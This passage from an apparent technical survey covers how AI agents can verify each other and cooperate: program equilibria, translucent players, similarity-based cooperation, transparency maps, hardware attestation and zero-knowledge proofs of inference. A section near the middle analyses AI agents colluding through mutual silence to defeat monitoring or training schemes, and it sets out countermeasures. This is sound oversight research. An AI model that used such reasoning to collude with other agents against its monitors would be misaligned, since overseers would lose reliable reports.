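Critch and colleagues argue that formal logic isn't essential and that the results should extend to any agents that can represent numbers and computable functions, derive new beliefs from old ones, and reason about how they derive beliefs and how much effort this takes. They consider these abilities features of general intelligence. A capable language model may have all three to some degree. But the theorem also requires reasoning reliable enough that a proof of cooperation guarantees cooperation, and a model that sometimes makes mistakes doesn't meet that condition. Their suggestion is a reasonable hypothesis about such agents, but so far no theorem covers them.

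They also show that DupocBot can tolerate some randomness. In their version, a program cooperates with probability $q$ if it proves that its opponent will cooperate with probability at least $q$. If two such programs have a large enough budget, the probability that both cooperate is at least $2q - 1$, or $q^2$ if their random choices are independent. For $q = 0.95$, this is at least 90%. However, only the final move is random. Each program still needs an exact proof about the other's probabilities, which is no easier to obtain for a neural network.

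Levine suggests logical induction for cases where an agent has no proof yet. A logical inductor assigns each mathematical statement a probability and revises it as it proves more theorems. The probabilities must be good enough that no efficient trader with limited losses could make unlimited profits by betting against them. An agent could become 90% confident that its opponent will cooperate without proving it. But FairBot was protected against exploitation by the soundness of its proof system, and 90% confidence provides no such guarantee. An opponent that understood how the agent assigns probabilities might be able to look trustworthy and then defect.

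A more practical option is to keep the network out of the decision that needs a proof. As with the trading program whose last line caps every offer, a short piece of ordinary code could decide whether to cooperate, while the network handled everything else. The opponent would then have to prove something about only the short code, provided that the network couldn't bypass it. DupocBot gives other designers a reason to build programs this way, because it cooperates only with opponents whose cooperation it can verify. It defects against a cooperative program that nobody can analyse, just as it does against DefectBot. Separating out the decision works only if the short code can recognise cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation is a single move, but in a long negotiation, the network might be able to cheat in ways that the short code would count as cooperation.

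## When agents see only part of each other

DupocBot has to read its opponent's complete text and prove something about it. Most agents know far less about each other, but sometimes a hint is enough. Suppose Bill and Rose both intend to cooperate. If Bill switches to defection, Rose notices with probability $q$ before she moves, and then she defects too. He gets 2 if he cooperates. If he defects, he gets 3 when she doesn't notice and 0 when she does. Cooperating is therefore at least as good for him when

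$$2 \ge 3(1-q), \quad\text{or}\quad q \ge \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

A one-in-three chance of noticing is enough, and Rose doesn't have to know what Bill wants or how he decides.

### Players who may give themselves away

Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, call players translucent if others may detect a change in their plans. In their example, two firms are deciding whether to sue each other. Suing brings a small reward $r$, and being sued costs a large penalty $p$. Each firm believes that its board's decision will leak with probability $\epsilon$, and that the other firm will sue if it learns of a plan to sue. Neither firm then wants to sue if $p\epsilon > r$, so with a 5% chance of a leak, the penalty must be more than twenty times the reward to deter them. Halpern and Pass also remark that two countries might both benefit from spying on each other.

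Standard game theory assumes that a player who considers switching to another choice keeps the same beliefs about what the others will do. Without that assumption, many more choices can be rational. Halpern and Pass show that some set of beliefs can justify a choice unless the best possible payoff from that choice is lower than the worst possible payoff from another. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating can bring 2 and defecting can bring as little as 0, so some beliefs can justify cooperating.

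The test can still rule out many choices when players apply it repeatedly. Suppose two players each name a whole number from 1 to 100. Both receive the smaller number in dollars, and whoever named the larger one gets 50 cents extra. Naming 1 brings at most $1, while any other number brings at least $1.50, so nobody names 1. Once both players know that, naming 2 brings at most $2 and anything higher brings at least $2.50, so nobody names 2 either. The same reasoning eliminates each number in turn until only 100 is left. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, though, the test rules out neither choice, so the theory makes no prediction without a probability of detection.

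Capraro and Halpern (2014), in *Translucent Players*, use the idea to explain why people often cooperate with strangers in one-off laboratory games. Suppose cooperating costs a player $c$ and gives the other player $b$. The player believes that the other intends to cooperate with probability $\beta$, and would notice a switch to defection with probability $\alpha$. Cooperating has an expected payoff of $\beta b - c$, and defecting has one of $(1-\alpha)\beta b$, so cooperating is at least as good when

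$$\alpha\beta b \ge c.$$

With $b = 3$, $c = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, this gives the limit of one third again. If Bill thinks Rose is 50% likely to cooperate, $\alpha$ has to be at least two thirds. If he thinks she is less than one-third likely to cooperate, even certain detection wouldn't persuade him to cooperate, because she probably wouldn't cooperate anyway.

The same reasoning applies to larger groups. In a public goods game, each of $N$ players has a dollar to keep or put in a common pot, and every dollar in the pot pays each player $\rho$ dollars, where $\rho$ is less than 1. A player who keeps the dollar gains $1-\rho$, but risks losing $\rho$ for each other player who notices and withdraws a contribution. Contributing is the better choice when $\alpha\beta\rho(N-1) \ge 1-\rho$. If $\rho$ is 0.5, $\alpha\beta$ must be at least 0.5 in a group of three, but only 0.1 in a group of eleven.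 Experiments do find that people contribute more in larger groups and when $\rho$ is higher.

The model gets these directions right, but $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are free parameters, so it doesn't predict how much people will cooperate. It also needs a reason why anonymous players at computers would think that others could notice anything. Capraro and Halpern answer that people carry over beliefs from everyday life, where their faces and voices give them away. They cite experiments in which pictures of watching eyes made people give more and litter less. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, since such pictures might also remind people of social norms.

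Capraro and Halpern don't assume that the other players are rational. A conference version of the paper, *Translucent Players* (2016), also mentions translucent equilibrium, a stricter concept that does assume this. This equilibrium rules out one player cooperating while the other defects, because the cooperator gets −1 and would get at least 0 by defecting, however the other player responded.

### Seeing only how similar the other program is

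Programs might receive a signal designed to help them cooperate. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies games in which each program receives a single number that measures how different the two programs are. A mediator might supply the number, or the agents might see that their programs came from the same code base, but the information has to be credible either way.

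In the simplest example, each program has a threshold and sees the difference between the two thresholds plus some noise. The noise is drawn separately for each program, uniformly between 0 and 1. A program cooperates if the number it sees is no higher than its own threshold. If both thresholds are 1, both programs always cooperate.

Suppose Bill lowers his threshold to $1-x$, where $x$ is at most one half. The difference is now $x$, so Rose's program cooperates with probability $1-x$. Bill's program sees higher numbers and also has a lower threshold, so it cooperates with probability $1-2x$. In the running example, his expected payoff is

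$$3(1-x) - (1-2x) = 2 - x,$$

which is less than the 2 he had before. He defects twice as often as she does in response, but her cooperation is worth three times what his costs him. With this kind of noise, full cooperation is an equilibrium whenever the benefit is at least twice the cost.

Two thresholds of one half also form an equilibrium, in which each program cooperates half the time. So do any two thresholds of zero or below, in which case both programs always defect. The possible equilibria also depend on the shape of the noise. If the benefit is exactly twice the cost and the noise follows a bell curve, equilibrium thresholds can't be above the centre of the curve, so even identical programs cooperate at most half the time.

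Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem. Any outcome that gives each player at least their minimax payoff is an equilibrium under some measure of difference, even if the measure can only be 0 or 1. The proof uses a measure that is 0 when both players submit the expected programs and 1 when one of them deviates, and the other player's program then punishes the deviator. This is much like the text matching behind Tennenholtz's theorem, except that the comparison is built into the measure instead of the programs. Very little information can therefore support cooperation, provided someone chooses exactly the right information.

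More natural measures of difference allow fewer outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues consider measures that treat both players alike, are lowest for exact copies, and reveal little when programs are very different. For symmetric games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player's action adds a fixed amount to each payoff, they prove that if an equilibrium gives the players unequal payoffs, another equilibrium is at least as good for both and better for one. This is because the player who is doing worse could submit a copy of the other's program. The result removes much of the bargaining problem left by text matching, where Bill and Rose might each hold out for the program that favoured them.

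### Learning to cooperate with similar programs

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether neural networks could find such equilibria through training. They built a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating is a complicated task. To cooperate, a network has to produce outputs close to those of one fixed function, and to defect, outputs close to those of another. Each player gets −1 if both fully cooperate and −5 if both fully defect. The two networks took turns training, each to maximize its own payoff against the other's current version.

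When the networks started from random settings, they learned to defect, with an average payoff of −5.26 over 26 runs. A network gains from cooperating with similar opponents only if its opponent already does the same, and neither network was likely to start doing so by chance.

The researchers then added a pretraining stage in which each network learned to do well against a copy of itself and against randomly generated networks. After that, 26 of 28 runs ended in partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 runs was about −2.77, and the two players' payoffs typically differed by only about 0.04. Ordinary training methods can therefore reach the cooperative equilibria, but only with this pretraining. The networks cooperated almost fully after pretraining, then partly unlearned cooperation while training against each other. Pretraining also taught them to tell copies from random networks,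 which is easier than telling a cooperative opponent from a skilled one that intends to defect.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) defines a simpler equilibrium that doesn't specify how programs respond to a score. A player considering a deviation assumes that a similar player will make the same deviation with probability $b$. At $b = 0$ this is ordinary Nash equilibrium for symmetric choices. In the running example, deviating from mutual cooperation brings $3(1-b)$ on average, so cooperation is stable when $b$ is at least one third. Deviating from mutual defection brings $2b - (1-b)$, which is positive when $b$ is above one third, so mutual defection is then unstable. In other games in the paper, cooperation becomes the only equilibrium when similarity is above 1/2 or 2/3, depending on the game.

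The limit of one third is the same as for translucent players, but the reasoning is different. A translucent Bill expects Rose to react if he defects. Here she may never learn that he defected, and his choice is only evidence about hers. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether such evidence gives him a reason to cooperate. Oesterheld and colleagues avoid the dispute by analysing the people who submit the programs, since changing a program actually changes the score that the other program receives.

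### Transparency maps and undetectable deviations

A similarity score is one kind of partial information. Duclaux and colleagues describe partial information in general with a transparency map, which specifies what each program learns about the other. Both players choose from a fixed library of programs, and each program receives a list of how likely each library program is to be its opponent. Under full transparency, the list gives probability 1 to the actual opponent, and with no transparency, the list is the same whoever the opponent is.

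Let $\tau_R(P)$ be what Rose's program learns when Bill submits $P$, and let $\tau_B(Q)$ be what Bill's program learns when Rose submits $Q$. Bill has undetectable deviations if, for every program $P$ he might submit, every input $\mu$ his program might receive, and every action $x$, the library contains a program $P'$ such that:

1. $\tau_R(P') = \tau_R(P)$, so Rose's program can't tell the two apart.
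2. $P'$ plays $x$ when it receives $\mu$.

Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of program equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria of the original game. The theorem covers equilibria in which neither player chooses a program at random. The proof is short:

1. Suppose $P$ and $Q$ form a program equilibrium in which Bill's program plays $a$ and Rose's plays $b$. Let $x$ be Bill's best reply to $b$.
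2. Since Bill has undetectable deviations, he could submit some $P'$ that looks the same as $P$ to Rose's program and plays $x$ when it receives $\tau_B(Q)$.
3. Rose's program would receive the same input as before, so it would still play $b$. Bill would get his payoff for playing $x$ against $b$.
4. In an equilibrium he can't gain by switching, so $a$ must be as good a reply to $b$ as $x$ is. The same argument applies to Rose, so $a$ and $b$ form a Nash equilibrium.
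5. Conversely, if $a$ and $b$ form a Nash equilibrium, the players can submit programs that always play them. Neither can change the other's action, so neither can gain by switching.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only mutual defection remains, even if just one player has undetectable deviations. If that player is Bill, the first four steps show that he defects, and Rose then does better with DefectBot than with any program that cooperates.

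Rose could see 99% of Bill's code and still learn nothing useful if the hidden 1% can override the rest. But undetectable deviations require at least as many indistinguishable programs as there are actions, so they are impossible if the map identifies every program exactly. Cooperation may then be possible, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

If Rose's program knows Bill's only from tests that his program can recognise, Bill can deviate without being detected, so even ten thousand such tests support no more cooperation than none would.

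Four tests that the program might mistake for the real game can be more useful than ten thousand that it always recognises. Suppose each of the four has an independent 10% chance of being indistinguishable from the real game, and Rose defects if she sees any defection. A program that defects whenever the game looks real passes all four with probability $0.9^4$, or about 0.66. Its owner expects about $3 \times 0.66 = 1.97$, slightly less than the 2 from cooperating. Defecting only some of the time doesn't help either.

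### How much transparency eight programs need

Duclaux and colleagues computed the equilibria for a library of eight programs to see what happens between the two extremes. Five of them, CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot, CupodBot and DBot, work as described earlier. TitForTatBot copies what its opponent does against CooperateBot. OBot cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot. EBot defects against any program that cooperates with DefectBot. It cooperates with the rest if they cooperate with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors them.

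Under full transparency, the equilibria fall into three groups:

| Programs in use | Probability of mutual cooperation | Payoff to each player |
|---|---|---|
| DupocBot, alone or mixed with CooperateBot and TitForTatBot | 1 | 2 |
| CooperateBot (1/2), OBot (1/3) and EBot (1/6) | 11/18 | 1.5 |
| DefectBot, alone or mixed with OBot | 0 | 0 |

In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players use DupocBot with probability at least 1/9. Neither player can use CooperateBot with probability above 2/3, because the other player could then earn more than $3 \times 2/3 = 2$ by using DefectBot to exploit it.

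Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which programs that earn more than average become more common. All 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations ended in full cooperation, although mutual defection is also an equilibrium.

They then reduced transparency in two ways. With behavioural signals, a program tends to mistake its opponent for one that makes similar moves, and with syntactic signals, for one that has similar code. The transparency level $t$ is the share of the initial uncertainty that a signal removes on average. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes 3 bits, so a signal that narrowed them down to four would remove 1 bit and have a level of one third.

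Each program also has a caution level $\alpha$. It considers every possible opponent on its list, works out which ones it would cooperate with, and cooperates if their total probability is at least $\alpha$. Suppose a cautious version of DupocBot receives a list that gives DupocBot a probability of 50%, CooperateBot 30% and DefectBot 20%. It would cooperate with the first two, which add up to 80%, so it cooperates at $\alpha = 0.8$ and defects at 0.9. Unlike DupocBot, it can lose, because its owner gets −1 if it cooperates and the opponent is DefectBot.

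For each caution level, the table shows the lowest transparency at which a fully cooperative equilibrium exists, to the nearest hundredth tested:

| Caution | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change is abrupt. With behavioural signals and a caution level of 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 is mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appears and every simulated population reaches it. Below the thresholds, populations end in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges with behavioural signals, where they keep cycling and cooperate about a fifth of the time.

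These thresholds depend on how the programs use their information. In both families of signals, whenever transparency is above zero, the actual opponent has the highest probability on the list. A program that picked the top entry would always identify its opponent, even at a transparency of 0.01. The experiments show how much transparency is enough for programs that add up probabilities and compare the total with a threshold. Programs that took into account how the list was generated might need much less.

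The results also depend on the library, though not very strongly under full transparency. Duclaux and colleagues repeated that analysis with seven, ten and twelve programs and found the same three levels of cooperation. Every population reached full cooperation with seven and twelve programs, and 97.5% did with ten. The ten-program library adds DupocTrollBot, which cooperates with DefectBot but defects against DupocBot, so it rewards the program that DupocBot is supposed to drive out. The researchers calculated the partial-transparency thresholds only for the original eight programs.

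The undecided matches matter more. The main results assume that DupocBot can't find a short enough proof that DBot or EBot will cooperate with it. If it can, 95.9% of populations still reach full cooperation under full transparency. With partial transparency, cooperation still appears at high levels, but there is no longer a single threshold. At the higher caution levels, fully cooperative equilibria appear at some low levels of transparency, disappear as transparency rises, and return as it rises further. Whether full cooperation has a single threshold in this library therefore depends on an unsolved problem about proof length.

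### When others would prefer less transparency

Players are sometimes better off with only a partial view of each other. Someone who can predict a robot's exact moves in rock-paper-scissors wins every round, but learning that it picks each move with probability one third doesn't help. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in some games where the simulated player needs privacy, revealing only its move probabilities leads to a better overall result than revealing its exact move.

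People outside the game may have stronger reasons to object. One of Capraro and Halpern's examples of cooperation is a group of firms that all charge the highest price customers will pay. The firms profit if each expects the others to notice a price cut, but customers pay more as a result.

Duclaux and colleagues have a similar concern about methods of training and supervising AI that rely on one agent to challenge or report another. If each agent would gain by reporting the other but both prefer that neither does, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma in which staying silent is cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues call this silence collusion when it defeats the purpose of the training or supervision. Everything that helped programs cooperate in their experiments would then help them collude.

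A designer who wants to prevent collusion could try to keep $q$, the probability that an agent notices the other's intention to report, below one third. The designer could also increase the reward for reporting. If an agent that reports a silent partner gets $T$ instead of 3, silence is stable only if $2 \ge (1-q)T$. With $T = 10$, $q$ would have to be at least 0.8. This assumes that the agents value the reward and can't secretly share it.

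An overseer can also inspect both agents without letting them inspect each other, so oversight doesn't require mutual transparency. But withholding their code from each other may not be enough to prevent cooperation. Two copies of the same model already know that they are similar, and in the results on similarity, that knowledge alone could sustain cooperation. Using different models as agent and monitor would weaken this basis for cooperation, unless the two reason in much the same way.

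## Proving which program is running, and choosing to reveal it

In a program game, each program receives the real source code of its opponent. In practice, Rose could show Bill a copy of FairBot but run DefectBot. Bill's program would correctly prove that FairBot cooperates, but he would get −1 because DefectBot defects.

Sceptics have argued that an agent can fake any source code it shows, and that more capable agents will produce more convincing fakes. A separate problem is that even if Rose shows her real program today, she may replace it tomorrow, after Bill has done his part.

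### Building a successor together

In 2009, Wei Dai proposed that two agents could get around both problems by jointly building a third. They agree on a program, build a machine to run it while each watches the other, hand over all their resources to the new machine and shut down. Neither agent has to trust that a copy of the other's code is accurate, because both saw what went into the new machine. The old programs no longer control anything, so it doesn't matter what they might have done later. Dai adapted an idea of Tim Freeman's, in which an agent proves what code it runs by rebuilding itself under the other's supervision.

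His simplest model uses a construction service. Each player sends it a program, and it builds one machine for each distinct text it receives. Each player then decides whether to let the machine make their move. Suppose Bill and Rose send the same program, which cooperates if both players have handed their moves to the machine running it and otherwise defects. If Rose keeps her move or sends a different program, the machine that has Bill's move defects. The arrangement is therefore an equilibrium for much the same reason that a pair of CliqueBots is.

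One participant objected that somebody has to hand over their resources first, and the other could then keep everything. Wei Dai replied that the new program can allow for this. If only Bill has transferred his resources, the program does exactly what Bill would have done on his own, so he loses nothing by going first. Another participant pointed out that the agents still have to bargain over which program to build. Wei Dai agreed, and said he was trying to replace courts, not bargaining.

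The objection that Bill can't see what Rose has held back is harder to answer. She might transfer every account he knows about and keep a hidden one, or leave a second copy of herself running elsewhere. A defender of joint construction argued in a later discussion that the successor would outcompete anything she kept back, but that depends on how much she hid. Watching the construction helps only if Bill understands the hardware well enough to notice a component that shouldn't be there. Wei Dai acknowledged that he was assuming the necessary technology would exist.

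### Hardware attestation

Some existing chips can provide evidence about a program without anyone rebuilding it. They have an enclave, an area that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. Following the procedure in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026), Rose could prove to Bill which program produced an answer:

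1. Rose loads the program into an enclave, and the hardware computes a short fingerprint of it. Changing a single character would change the fingerprint.
2. The program receives an input, produces an output, and computes a second fingerprint from the two.
3. The hardware signs both fingerprints with a key that Bill can trace back to the manufacturer.
4. Bill checks the signature. He then computes the fingerprints himself, from the program Rose showed him and from the input and output, and compares them with the signed ones.

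If everything matches, Bill knows that this program received this input and gave this output. A large model also needs a graphics processor (GPU), which has to supply its own signed report.

The fingerprint describes the software at launch. If the program later loads new instructions from outside, Bill has to read the program's text to work out what those might be. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version of the technology, stresses that it protects the execution environment, "not the program running inside it". It would not remove a bug that lets an outsider take over Rose's program.

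Attestation also doesn't show that Rose is running nothing else. The attested program could leave Bill's money alone while another of her programs took it. The guarantee is stronger if the attested program holds the only key to the account, which is why Wei Dai's agents hand over their resources.

If Bill's and Rose's programs each contain the other's fingerprint to check against, neither player can finish writing until the other has. They can avoid this by using the same text, because each program can then get its own fingerprint from the hardware and require the other's to match. This is in effect CliqueBot with a signature added. *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (2026) applies the theorem behind quining to mutual attestation. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) describes Omega, a design for AI agents in which other agents, models and tools must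 pass attestation before they can influence what runs.

Bill doesn't have to trust Rose's operating system or her administrators, but he does have to trust the chip's manufacturer and worry about physical attacks. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) reports that researchers have broken into the connection between processor and memory with equipment costing less than $1,000. After one such attack, TEE.fail, Intel (2025) repeated that its technology doesn't aim to prevent physical attacks of this type. This is a serious gap for Bill, because Rose herself may have physical access to the machine, and an ordinary attestation report doesn't reveal where the machine is. *Proof of Cloud* proposes adding a signature from a cloud provider to show that the machine is in its data centre, but Bill would then have to trust the provider as well.

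The loss of speed can be small. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports that models on Nvidia's H100 GPUs processed 4–8% fewer words per second. For the newer B200, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports losses of about 1–3% with careful configuration, 30–40% with standard software, and 10–13% for training. Asad and Grunseid work for a vendor, Confidential.ai, and they measured neither the security of the enclave nor the time that attestation takes. But their explanation for the large losses is convincing. Each command to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer in this mode, and standard software sends many commands. In a synthetic test, bundling 181 commands into one reduced the slowdown from 141% to 4%.

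Rose may not want to show Bill her program. She can still attest to its fingerprint, but he learns very little from the fingerprint of unknown code. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a solution in which an auditor inspects the code and ties the verdict to the code's fingerprint, and Bill checks that the running program has the same fingerprint. He never sees the code, but he has to trust the audit.

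### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show that an output came from a particular model without revealing the model's weights. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain how such a proof works:

1. Rose publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of the weights that prevents her from changing them later.
2. She runs the model and writes the whole calculation as equations between whole numbers. For functions that are awkward to write this way, she shows that each input and output appears in an agreed table.
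3. She commits to all the intermediate results and proves that they satisfy the equations.
4. Bill checks the proof against the commitment, the input and the output.

Most of the calculation is matrix multiplication, and each entry in the result is a long sum. A method called sumcheck lets Bill verify a sum without adding it up. Suppose Rose claims that $g(x,y) = 1 + 2x + 3xy$ adds up to 11 over the four cases in which $x$ and $y$ are each 0 or 1.

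1. Rose adds up the two values of $y$ and sends Bill the result, $2 + 7x$. This is 2 at $x = 0$ and 9 at $x = 1$, and he checks that they add up to 11.
2. Bill picks a random value for $x$, say 5, which turns her formula into 37. Rose sends $g(5,y) = 11 + 15y$. This is 11 at $y = 0$ and 26 at $y = 1$, and he checks that they add up to 37.
3. Bill picks a random value for $y$, say 3, which turns the new formula into 56. He compares this with $g(5,3)$, which is also 56.

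If Rose had claimed 12, the true formula would have failed the first check, so she would have had to send a false one. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so she would escape only if Bill happened to pick the crossing point in one of the rounds. In real systems, Bill picks from so many numbers that this almost never happens. A sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. In a real proof, Bill gets the last value from Rose's commitments, and further steps hide the numbers from him.

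Bill has to trust the mathematics behind the cryptography and the software that checks the proof, but he doesn't have to trust a chip manufacturer. The drawback is the computing time Rose needs to produce the proof. Xia and colleagues report 803 seconds to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters processed a prompt of 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words). *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports 388 seconds to produce a proof for a model with 7 billion parameters and 2.4 seconds to check it. Proving a single step of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

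*DiFR* (2025) repeats an estimate that a 2,000-token answer from the 13-billion-parameter model would need 23 days of commitments and 18 days of proofs. This looks too high because it assumes a new commitment and a separate proof for every token. Xia and colleagues note that Rose can reuse the commitment to the weights, and that newer systems prove a whole answer at once. One of these handles 86–174 tokens a minute, though only for models with up to 270 million parameters. They also list a company's claim, from a blog post without peer review, of 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion parameters. If that claim holds up, proving an answer has become much faster.

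Checks that need less computation rely on less certain assumptions. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a check in which the provider reveals the values along a path through the network. Bill can check them in about 12 milliseconds, but he must assume that a different model would have produced noticeably different values.

Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs authenticate a program without establishing its goal. DefectBot can run in an enclave with a valid signature. Bill may find attested code as hard to understand as before, and a zero-knowledge proof may not give him any code to read. From the proof, he learns that the committed weights produced the answer "I will cooperate", but not why or what they would produce for the next input.

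### When silence gives an agent away

An agent that can prove something about itself must also decide whether to. Suppose Rose offers Bill the use of her program, which is worth 1, 2 or 3 to him with equal probability. She knows the value, and he pays whatever he expects it to be. She can prove the true value or stay silent, but she can't prove a false one.

| Programs whose owners stay silent | What Bill pays for a silent owner's program | Who gains by proving the value |
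|---|---|---|
| Worth 1, 2 or 3 | 2 | The owner of a program worth 3 |
| Worth 1 or 2 | 1.5 | The owner of a program worth 2 |
| Worth 1 | 1 | Nobody |

Suppose equal numbers of programs are worth 1, 2 and 3, and buyers value any program without a proof at the average, 2. The owner of a program worth 3 will provide a proof to get the full 3. The remaining programs average 1.5, so the owner of a program worth 2 will provide a proof too. After that, buyers can conclude that any program without a proof is worth 1. Economists call this unraveling. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) traces the argument to papers by Paul Milgrom and Sanford Grossman in 1981.

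Unraveling requires proof, because an owner who can only make claims will claim 3 even if her program is worth 1. It can also stop partway if Bill doesn't know whether Rose can prove her program's value. Suppose that of every twelve owners, four have programs worth 1, four worth 2 and four worth 3, and half of each group can't prove anything. The silent owners are then those six and the two who could prove that their program is worth 1. Their programs are worth 1.75 on average, so an owner who could prove a value of 1 does better by staying silent.

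A costly proof has a similar effect. If the proof costs 0.6, the owner of the middle program would keep only 1.4 after proving its value, so the owner prefers to stay silent and receive 1.5. Zero-knowledge proofs for large models may still be expensive enough to have this effect.

Rose may also stay silent because Bill would use the information against her. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies cases in which the informed side prefers to keep the other side uninformed. For example, if Rose proves the lowest price she would accept, Bill will offer exactly that.

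DiGiovanni and Clifton give a more dramatic example, in which two countries dispute a territory. Let Bill and Rose be their rulers and the territory be worth 1. Bill offers Rose a share, and if she refuses, they fight a war that costs each of them 0.1. Rose's army is either strong, and wins 80% of the time, or weak, and wins 20% of the time. Bill thinks there is a 20% chance it is strong. A strong Rose expects $0.8 - 0.1 = 0.7$ from war, and a weak one expects 0.1. Offering 0.7 would always keep the peace, but would leave Bill only 0.3. Offering 0.1 brings him 0.74 on average, so he offers 0.1, and a strong Rose goes to war.

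Rose could let inspectors in to see how strong she is, but they would also find out which of two places is her army's weak point. Suppose a surprise attack on the weak point raises Bill's payoff by 0.1 and lowers hers by 0.3, while an attack on the other place lowers his by 0.2. Bill won't attack if he has to guess, but he will if he knows where the weak point is. Inspection would reduce a strong Rose's payoff from 0.7 to 0.4, even if it led to a better offer. She refuses inspection whether she is strong or weak, so Bill learns nothing from her refusal.

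### Disclosure on conditions

Rose would benefit from a program that reveals her secrets only if Bill's program will not exploit them. DiGiovanni and Clifton extend program games to allow this. A player's private information is called their type, and Rose's type is her strength and the location of her weak point. Each program determines its owner's move and whether to disclose its owner's type to each other player, and both can depend on the other programs.

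Suppose the programs are written for an agreement in which a strong Rose gets 0.8 of the territory, a weak Rose gets 0.1, and Bill doesn't attack. If Bill's program is the expected one, Rose's program discloses her type and both programs carry out the agreement. Otherwise, Rose's program discloses nothing and rejects every offer. A strong Rose gets 0.8 instead of 0.7, and Bill expects 0.76 instead of 0.74. If Bill submits another program, he expects 0.58 from the war that follows.

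Their theorem covers any number of players. Let $x_j(t_j)$ be what player $j$ expects from an agreement when their type is $t_j$. The feasible payoffs that programs can sustain in equilibrium are exactly those for which the other players have a punishment $\tau_{-j}$ such that

$$x_j(t_j) \;\ge\; \max_{a_j}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\,u_j\big(t, (a_j, \tau_{-j}(t_{-j}))\big) \,\big|\, t_j\,\big] \quad \text{for every type } t_j.$$

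That is, no player of any type expects to gain by deviating and then responding as well as possible to the punishment. The punishment can depend on the punishers' types $t_{-j}$, so the punishers disclose their types to each other but not to the deviator, who might otherwise find a better response.

This is the folk theorem for program games with private information added, and it relies on several assumptions:

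- Nobody can disclose a false type, and everyone is able to disclose their exact type or nothing.
- Every program can make both its disclosures and its move depend on the other programs.
- The players start with the same beliefs about how likely each combination of types is.
- The players can all see a trustworthy random signal.

In an earlier theorem by Françoise Forges (2013), players could not verifiably disclose their types. The theorem therefore also required that no player could gain by pretending to have a different type, a requirement that rules out many efficient agreements. DiGiovanni and Clifton can drop this requirement because the programs check each type before acting on it.

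The proof relies on recognising the exact programs, as CliqueBot does. DiGiovanni and Clifton also give a version based on simulation, which in most cases discloses and cooperates only if the other programs do. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* notes that with two players it closely resembles the grounded FairBot, except that it carries out the agreement instead of cooperating and punishes instead of defecting. To end the chain of simulations, it discloses and cooperates unconditionally with a small probability $\epsilon$. If $u$ is the highest payoff in the game, nobody can gain more than

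$$u\left[\frac{1}{(1-\epsilon)^2} - 1\right]$$

by switching to another program that always finishes when the programs it runs do. For $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $u = 3$, this is about 0.06. The rare unconditional disclosures mean that a spy will occasionally learn Rose's secrets for nothing.

DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that players would still have to show that the code they share controls what they do. Sharing code also means that Bill might read Rose's secrets in her program before it decides whether to disclose them. To prevent this, she could keep the secrets in a separate module and show him only the part that contains her strategy. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (2023) describes how someone can even commit to hidden rules and later prove that an outcome followed from them.

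DiGiovanni and Clifton also suggest a secure box in which copies of both agents read each other's complete code. The copies can report only the moves and the disclosures that the programs have approved. If either copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents. An enclave could serve as such a box if neither player could tamper with the hardware. But the copies would still have to understand what they read, and DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that independently trained neural networks could recognise each other's commitments unless their developers had coordinated.

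## Detecting the goals of one's own parts

Detecting goals should be easier inside an agent than between agents, because an agent can in principle read the code of its own parts and run them as often as it likes, without bargaining for access or asking for a hardware signature. But some part of the agent has to do the inspecting, and the rest of the agent has to decide whether to believe the result.

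### When a part has a goal of its own

Most parts of a program have no goal. In a chess program, the routine that lists the legal moves just carries out fixed steps. The routine that picks a move has a goal if it compares the moves and takes the one with the highest score. A subsystem is a part that selects among options by some criterion, and that criterion is its goal.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) similarly defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Whether a system is an optimiser therefore depends on its internal structure, not its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser because its designer did the searching. DefectBot has no goal on this definition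 because it does not search either.

If a programmer wrote the criterion, anyone with the code can read it, but it may still be a bad one. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a house-building agent with a part that cares only about stairs. The agent needs such parts because it can't solve the whole problem at once. It also wants stairs that suit the house, but a part that considered the whole house would be a second house-building agent.

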